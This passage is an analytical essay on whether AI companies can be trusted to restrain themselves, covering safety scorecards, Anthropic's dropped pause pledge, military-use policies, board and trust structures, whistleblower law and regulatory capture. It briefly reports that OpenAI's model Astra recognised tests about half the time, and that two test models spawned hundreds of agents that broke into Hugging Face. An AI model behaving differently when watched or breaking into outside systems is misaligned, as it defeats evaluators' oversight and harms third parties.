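These scores rate documents, not conduct, so a careful company that writes little scores badly, and a careless one could score well if its document is well written. The standard is also deliberately high for a field much younger than aviation. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. They disclose this, but it is still a reason for caution about G42's ranking.

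### Grades from a campaigning institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including outside testing, lawsuits and the treatment of whistleblowers. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

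The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the institute's experts share its concerns. Some of the indicators reflect this position. One is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company that sincerely disagrees with the call loses credit for that. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The experts could also weigh the indicators within each category as they liked.

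Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose buyers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection is reasonable for ordinary business uses but less convincing for catastrophic misuse, since a criminal who downloads a model will not add safety controls to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in all three studies. The studies' very different methods make this agreement more credible, although all three reward companies for publishing. They disagree about other companies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit, while the institute's experts graded Google DeepMind well above Meta.

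The Future of Life Institute admits it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. The other two studies have the same problem. A high score is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would keep a promise that had become expensive to keep. The history of particular promises is better evidence.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at the more dangerous levels. Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models' abilities advanced faster than the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

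Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. According to the Future of Life Institute, the old commitment became a "consideration" that depends on competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far.

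Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that governments would build on them, but this had only partly happened. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. In place of the pledge it dropped, the company promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular risk reports that outsiders would review.

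People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. An Anthropic employee argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy had always allowed revisions, including if rivals made no similar commitments. The policy's text supports this. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from the previous version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if Anthropic added little to the risk because a rival was less careful.

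But the employee also accepts that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is giving up hard commitments for arguments that it finds reasonable itself. His follow-up post with the same title adds that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

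Anthropic probably complied with the wording of its policy and, unlike some rivals, explained its reasons publicly. But a company is responsible for what it knowingly lets people believe it has promised, and by that standard Anthropic broke a promise. Nobody outside the company can say whether the old pledge would have forced a pause in 2026, because Anthropic changed it first.

Other companies weakened their rules too:

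- In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.
- Google DeepMind used to say that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" after further testing. In the next version it "may be updated if deemed necessary". The new text also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.
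- Meta has also retreated from its commitments to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute.

If every company measures itself against the others, one careless company lowers the standard for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both points are right, and they fit the game-theory model in which a firm benefits from being careful only if it expects its rival to be careful too.

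By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. All of them wanted well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute complains that nobody defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls Anthropic's version a pledge it will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. That may well be true, but a company that will stop only if others do can still be sincere. Nobody can test its sincerity until there is a way to check that the others have stopped.

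Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. But some of its newer promises are easier to check. In February 2026, it set a goal of building, by January 2027, a method for finding holes in its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed this goal in October. Anthropic judged its own work, and the goal was narrow, but it had a deadline and a standard of comparison that would have made a failure hard to disguise.

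### The bans on military use

Four frontier developers that once banned military uses of their AI have since relaxed those bans. The Future of Life Institute has collected the wording of the policies and the companies' reasons for changing them.

| Company | Earlier rule | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018 principles listed weapons under "applications we will not pursue" | Removed the list in February 2025 | A "complex geopolitical landscape", in which democracies should lead in AI |
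| OpenAI | Usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" | Removed the phrase in January 2024, but kept a rule against using its tools to "develop or use weapons" | Adversaries are increasingly using AI |
| Meta | Policy for its Llama models barred "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Made an exception in November 2024 for American agencies, their contractors and four allies | The United States and its allies should have the best tools |
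| Anthropic | Banned military applications | Offered its models to defence agencies from November 2024, but refuses mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Democracies need to defend themselves against autocracies |

Google's promise is the most revealing because it is clear that employees had asked for it. In 2018 more than 3,100 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its principles. Maven was worth less than $10 million, so leaving it cost little, though Google also withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion cloud contract.

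By 2025 military work had become more attractive. In July the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In April 2026 around 600 Google employees wrote to their chief executive opposing closer work with the Pentagon. Within weeks, reports confirmed a deal to use Google's Gemini model on classified networks.

Someone who thinks democratic armies should have good AI may welcome all four changes. The companies' reasons are serious, and the world did become more dangerous between 2018 and 2025. But their rivals were also winning contracts, and the public can't tell how much that influenced the companies' decisions. Google set no end date for its principles, but they lasted only until its leaders changed their minds, and an employee who had stayed because of them had no way to enforce them.

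The limits that remain have had at least one real test. Anthropic kept its two in 2026, although this cost it a Pentagon contract.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and began holding back its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find unknown security flaws and write working attacks on them without human help. It found thousands of these flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and a run could cost less than $50. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model but did not offer it to the general public. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards.

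Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. If he is right, few AI companies have given up as much through restraint. But the estimate is his own, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned from an earlier release.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to restrict the model. A wave of cyberattacks using it would have brought lawsuits and probably new laws. News of a model too dangerous to sell may also have impressed the businesses that buy Anthropic's other products. Even so, the restriction protected the people those attacks would have hurt, most of whom were not Anthropic's customers. When Facebook stopped recognising faces in photographs, it gave up much less than Anthropic did.

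The Mythos case also shows that a company can act more cautiously even as its promises weaken. Someone who read only Anthropic's new policy in February would have expected the company to become less cautious.

In 2026 OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company that they couldn't say whether it was safe.

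### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models do what people intend. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use that model for research that makes later models more capable.

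The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the length of the delay itself, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

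The 14-day wait could matter more. If it applied throughout AI's takeover of AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These forecasts are very uncertain because the events have no precedent.

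The estimated delay of two or three days is a poor measure of what the six weeks were for. If Anthropic uses them to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, the benefit could be large even if the model arrives on nearly the same date. But the estimate is evidence against any claim that the delay meaningfully slows AI.

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the work, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is ready. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

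However, Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic very likely did postpone something. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

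### Sincere restraint and advertising

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their concern. Albergotti based this on long experience of judging what companies say, which is some evidence but hard for others to check.

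Restraint is better evidence of sincerity when an insincere company would be unlikely to copy it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care about safety or to want only publicity. If a caring company would announce a six-week delay with a probability of 60%, and a publicity-seeking one with a probability of 40%, the announcement raises the chance that the company cares from 50% to 60%. If the probabilities of holding back its best model for four months are 50% and 10%, doing so raises the chance from 50% to 83%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the Mythos restriction is better evidence than the training delay.

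A company can also be sincere about its caution and advertise it. Amodei's race to the top depends on careful companies getting credit for their care, so it would be odd to hold that credit against them. The difference between sincerity and advertising would show if caution stopped earning credit, for example if a rival released a better model, customers left and the company still held back. Neither of Anthropic's decisions has yet been tested this way in public.

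Outsiders could learn more if a company stated in advance what would make it stop and let them confirm that it had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for something similar after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just occasional decisions to slow down. The White House accord of September 2026 encouraged companies to admit embedded evaluators, who could do some of this checking.

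Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei also doesn't explain how he would find out in time that he was wrong. The same post quotes Amodei's view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

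## Boards, charters and employees as checks from within

Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic lost confidence in its own safety is more credible if someone else can make the company stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some of that power to people who are supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. How effective that power is depends on who can remove those people and how others respond when they use it.

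### OpenAI's nonprofit and its profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Board members chose their own successors, and investors had no vote.

OpenAI also capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would keep anything beyond that. The cap reduced what investors could gain from winning a race to build powerful AI, but only for returns above the limit, so an investor who would be happy with 50 times her money had as much reason to hurry as before.

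### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the authority to do this, and no investor could overrule them. But nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

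Two Harvard legal scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, think this kind of oversight tends to backfire. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes their main precedent, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the distributor a permanent right to sell there. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman remains but most of the directors who thought he couldn't be trusted to run a safe company have left.

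But it isn't clear that the board fired Altman over safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority and had fired him because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. The crisis shows that a board with full legal authority can lose to its own staff, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

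The staff had financial motives as well as loyalty to Altman. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. The directors also explained very little in public. If they had published evidence that a model was dangerous, more employees might have stayed.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, resisted, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The change removed the profit cap and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%. OpenAI needed a deal because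 part of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on it.

California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a director of the company.
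- The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it.

These terms are much firmer than the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House. OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. Delaware obtained similar terms. Its attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. Not For Private Gain, a group of OpenAI's critics, called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but still thought it contrary to the charity's mission.

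The agreement has gaps. Advance notice gives California time to go to court but no veto, and the Foundation can give up the special shares that carry its control. The Foundation's directors also mostly oversee themselves. Fried told Gioino that Altman picked the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Delaware required only that two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, be off the company's board within a year.

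The committee had the power to stop the release of Astra in 2026, but OpenAI released the model despite its testers' doubts.

### Musk's suit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued over its turn toward profit. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

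The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on Musk's allegations. Musk said he would appeal.

The deadlines in the case show how hard it is to enforce a mission in court. For Musk's three claims, any harm had to occur after cutoff dates ranging from August 2021 to August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. By the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a donor who had waited to see what OpenAI would become was probably too late to sue.

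### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

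Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the directors to this. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

The majority is less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how Anthropic fills its seven seats:

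- The trust elects three directors on its own.
- Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold most of the votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal of this director. The founders will probably control that committee.

So the trust is sure of three of the seven votes and needs the founders' agreement to get a fourth. One of the founders, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is using an exemption for companies controlled by a single shareholder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

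A vacancy can also affect who controls the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), noted that one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not. Under the company's rules at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken a tie.

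The trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management. It could have done so in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause, because Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust about changes. The trustees may have agreed with the decision or objected in private.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Outside investors can't take control by buying them, because the seven founders jointly hold one share that always carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei doesn't control it alone. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes the share back 450 days later, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would then keep its board seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest.

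The listing also seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Before it, a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust, which Fried considers an advantage because trustees who fear removal won't go too far. Now the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is probably better for safety than leaving it to investors, since many employees joined because of the mission. But employees also own shares, and OpenAI's crisis showed that they may side against a board that endangers a share sale.

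For now, Anthropic's founders are its main protection against its investors, and the trust is a weaker protection against the founders. People who wanted a check on the Amodeis therefore have much less reason to be reassured than people who trust them.

Anthropic warned investors in its filing that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Mowshowitz still thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later, Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run without waiting for its rivals. The delay counts somewhat in Amodei's favour, though it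 was short and the company had just raised a record sum.

### Who can enforce a public purpose

The usual legal objection to public benefit corporations is that the public can't enforce the benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the company's purposes properly, though a bystander can still sue over an injury. Shareholders who sue will usually lose, because courts accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have made it. A purpose as broad as humanity's long-term benefit could justify either releasing or withholding almost any model.

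Listing on a stock exchange makes it easier for shareholders to bring such a suit. In a private company, those who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares, which would have cost about $22 billion at Anthropic's offer price. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, and several shareholders can combine their holdings. A few wealthy people who care about AI safety could therefore take Anthropic to court, though the court would still judge the directors by a very lenient standard.

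The objection applies only partly to OpenAI, because the attorneys general can act for the public. But they need to notice a problem first, and much of what they know comes from OpenAI.

Defenders reply that these structures have most of their effect without lawsuits. Directors of an ordinary company who want to give up profit to protect strangers have to argue that doing so will eventually pay off for shareholders. Anthropic's directors can say that the model is too dangerous, and the same legal leniency that protects careless directors would protect them. A stated mission also affects who applies for jobs and who agrees to join the board.

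The first part of this reply is right, but it helps only if directors want to refuse. The evidence on hiring is mixed. Anthropic has attracted many researchers who worry about AI, but according to Gioino, neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted a structure like these when they left OpenAI to found their own companies. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Two of the directors the trust has chosen, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. They have run large organisations, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

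### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave outsiders a much narrower but binding power. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for it through a separate trust, whose trustees can remove members for misconduct but not for their decisions. If the Oversight Board rules that a post must stay up or come down, Meta has to comply unless that would break the law. The Oversight Board can only make recommendations on Meta's wider policies, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

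In 2023 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have removed a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

The Oversight Board also can't force Meta to give it information. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, Facebook refused to answer seven of its 46 questions, including some about whether Facebook's design had amplified Trump's posts. The board has no authority over product design, which was at the centre of the Instagram cases. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later complained that the company had done this hastily and outside its usual procedure.

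A similar body for AI could perhaps decide individual disputes, such as whether a developer was right to ban a user, but it would be little help in deciding whether to release a model.

### What employees may say

Directors can act only on problems they know about, and employees usually learn of those problems first. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

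The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained such a provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and within days it released most former employees from the agreement. A nonprofit with a duty to humanity controlled the company throughout, but the practice ended because of a journalist's reporting rather than any action by the board.

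On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop suppressing criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

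California partly closed this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter, which makes it harder for directors to claim they were unaware of the concerns.

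The law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem has weaker protection. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to the press. By contrast, the EU has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, and that protection can extend to public disclosure, for example when the danger is imminent.

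### If caution would bankrupt the company

Suppose a board learns that its company's new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Fixing the model will take a year, but without revenue from it the company will run out of money in six months.

A long delay would not threaten Anthropic's survival today. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $79 billion by selling shares. It owes $69.8 billion over 12 months under its purchase and lease commitments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But those commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, so a long delay could threaten its survival in later years.

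The directors of an ordinary company could refuse to release the model if releasing it were illegal, or if they honestly thought a disaster would be worse for shareholders than bankruptcy. The second reason is weak here, because shareholders who are about to lose everything can't lose more if the model kills people. At Meta, Zuckerberg could also replace the directors, because he controls most of the votes.

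Anthropic's directors could lawfully let the company fail rather than release the model, or release it on the grounds that a bankrupt Anthropic would leave the field to less careful rivals. A court would probably accept either decision. If they chose to release it, the trust could replace the three directors it alone elects, but it would need one more vote to stop the release.

OpenAI's directors would not be allowed to consider investors' losses. They might still persuade themselves that the mission depends on OpenAI's survival, but the Foundation's committee could halt the release without their agreement. This is the strongest of the three arrangements on paper, but the committee would be telling thousands of employees that their shares were about to become worthless. In 2023, a much smaller threat was enough to defeat the board.

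Even a board determined to keep the model off the market might fail if the company went bankrupt. Creditors have no duty to the mission and would want the best price for the company's assets, the most valuable of which might well be the model.

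## The case for public regulation and the risk of capture

A board or a trust can restrain only its own company, and only while the people around it accept the restraint. People who want public regulation would have the restraint come from outside and apply to every developer. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier developers expose people to risks that those people never agreed to and can't escape by refusing to buy the product.
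2. Only a public authority can bind every competitor at once, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one.
3. A public authority answers to voters and courts, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners.
4. So a public authority should set binding rules for powerful AI and punish companies that break them.

The case for public regulation draws on what economists call the public-interest theory of regulation. It holds that governments step in where markets fail, for instance where prices don't reflect harm to bystanders, and that their rules make the public better off.

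The prisoner's dilemma between two AI firms shows what a rule that binds both can achieve. Each firm gains 1 by going fast instead of being careful, whatever its rival does. If a regulator fines firms 1.5 for going fast, a firm with a careful rival gets 2.5 for going fast and 3 for being careful, and a firm with a fast rival gets 0.5 and 1. Both firms will then be careful, and neither needs to trust the other. But if inspectors catch only half of the firms that go fast, the fine has to exceed 2 instead of 1. The fine also doesn't deter firms in countries that don't impose it, so national rules achieve less the closer foreign developers are to the frontier.

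### Starting from the laws that exist

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argued in a 2026 article that technology executives write as if no laws applied to AI companies. Product liability law already covers dangerous goods, negligence law covers carelessness, and consumer protection law covers unfair and deceptive practices. Executives can be personally liable for unlawful acts. Several judges have allowed such lawsuits against AI companies to proceed.

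One of Khan's examples is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two models that OpenAI was testing in 2026 generated more than 700 autonomous agents that broke into the platform together, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Khan wants state and federal enforcers to immediately hold executives accountable for such attacks. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

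Using existing law doesn't require a legislature to act. But courts mostly act after the harm, they took years to act against Meta, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Khan accepts that Congress must also legislate. She suggests mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up companies that control a critical technology along with its inputs and distribution. Breakups would leave each company with less power, but they could make the race worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having more competitors raised the chance of disaster.

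Khan also writes that Amodei has proposed letting AI companies police themselves. This is unfair to Amodei, who in June 2026 called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block releases.

### Assuming bad faith

*Zero Trust AI Governance*, a 2023 paper by the research centre AI Now Institute and the campaign groups Accountable Tech and EPIC, assumes that companies' good will cannot be relied on at all. Its three principles are that governments should enforce existing laws vigorously, that new rules should be simple prohibitions that are easy to administer, and that companies should have to prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful. The three groups complain that companies favour rules that take years to write, are too complex to enforce, or leave victims to hold companies accountable.

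The burden of proof probably matters more than the other two principles. OpenAI released Astra when its testers couldn't say whether it was safe. A regulator who could demand proof of safety would have stopped the release, but one who had to prove that Astra was dangerous could not have.

Nobody can prove a general-purpose model harmless. Drug companies can offer evidence of safety because a drug has a stated use and a dose, but people use a chatbot for whatever they like. Taken literally, a requirement that developers prove their models harmless before release would keep every frontier model off the market. Supporters who don't want that have to say how much evidence is enough, which makes the rules more complicated.

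Lawmakers can regulate large technology companies without believing that they are dishonest. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is honest, and a rule that restrains a dishonest company also works on an honest one, though it creates some needless paperwork.

### How an industry captures its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Companies want things that only the state can provide, such as the power to keep out new competitors, and politicians want votes and money. If a rule costs 100 million customers $3 a year each and brings five companies $60 million each, every one of those companies can afford a team of lobbyists to defend it, but no customer will spend a day fighting it to save $3.

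One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly each American route. It had let no new major airline into the market since its creation in 1938.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that scholars diagnose capture too easily. They say anyone alleging it should identify what the public interest required, and show that policy shifted away from that interest toward the industry's and that the industry intended and caused the shift. A rule that suits large companies may also suit the public. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it should but still more good than harm, which is a reason to repair the regulator rather than abolish it.

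In "corrosive" capture, companies use their influence to weaken rules instead of keeping rivals out. An AI regulator could fail in either way, by setting rules that only a few companies can afford to meet or by setting rules so weak that every company already meets them.

Capture need not last, either. In 1978, Congress opened air routes and fares to competition over the objections of most large airlines, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984.

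### Ignorance, delay and small companies

Even a regulator that hasn't been captured can fail because it knows too little. An opinion article in City Journal argues that no one in government can or should try to work out sensible rules for AI, so the companies causing the disruption will have to write them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei draws on Anthropic's experience with its own policy to warn that a fixed list of requirements can easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Such a list is much harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy.

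City Journal's conclusion doesn't follow, though, because the law can make companies disclose what they know and officials don't. Officials will still depend on what the companies tell them. According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists in November 2026 that Brussels had learned of some AI incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

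Legislation is also slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, will not apply until December 2027.

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, because many of them don't depend on a company's size. If tests, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue but 4% for one with $500 million, and it would bankrupt most start-ups. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, which weakens this objection to regulation a lot. Still, a company approaching the exemption's size limit would have a reason to stay below it or to sell itself to a larger rival.

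### What aviation shows

Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The FAA's record includes a major success and a terrible failure.

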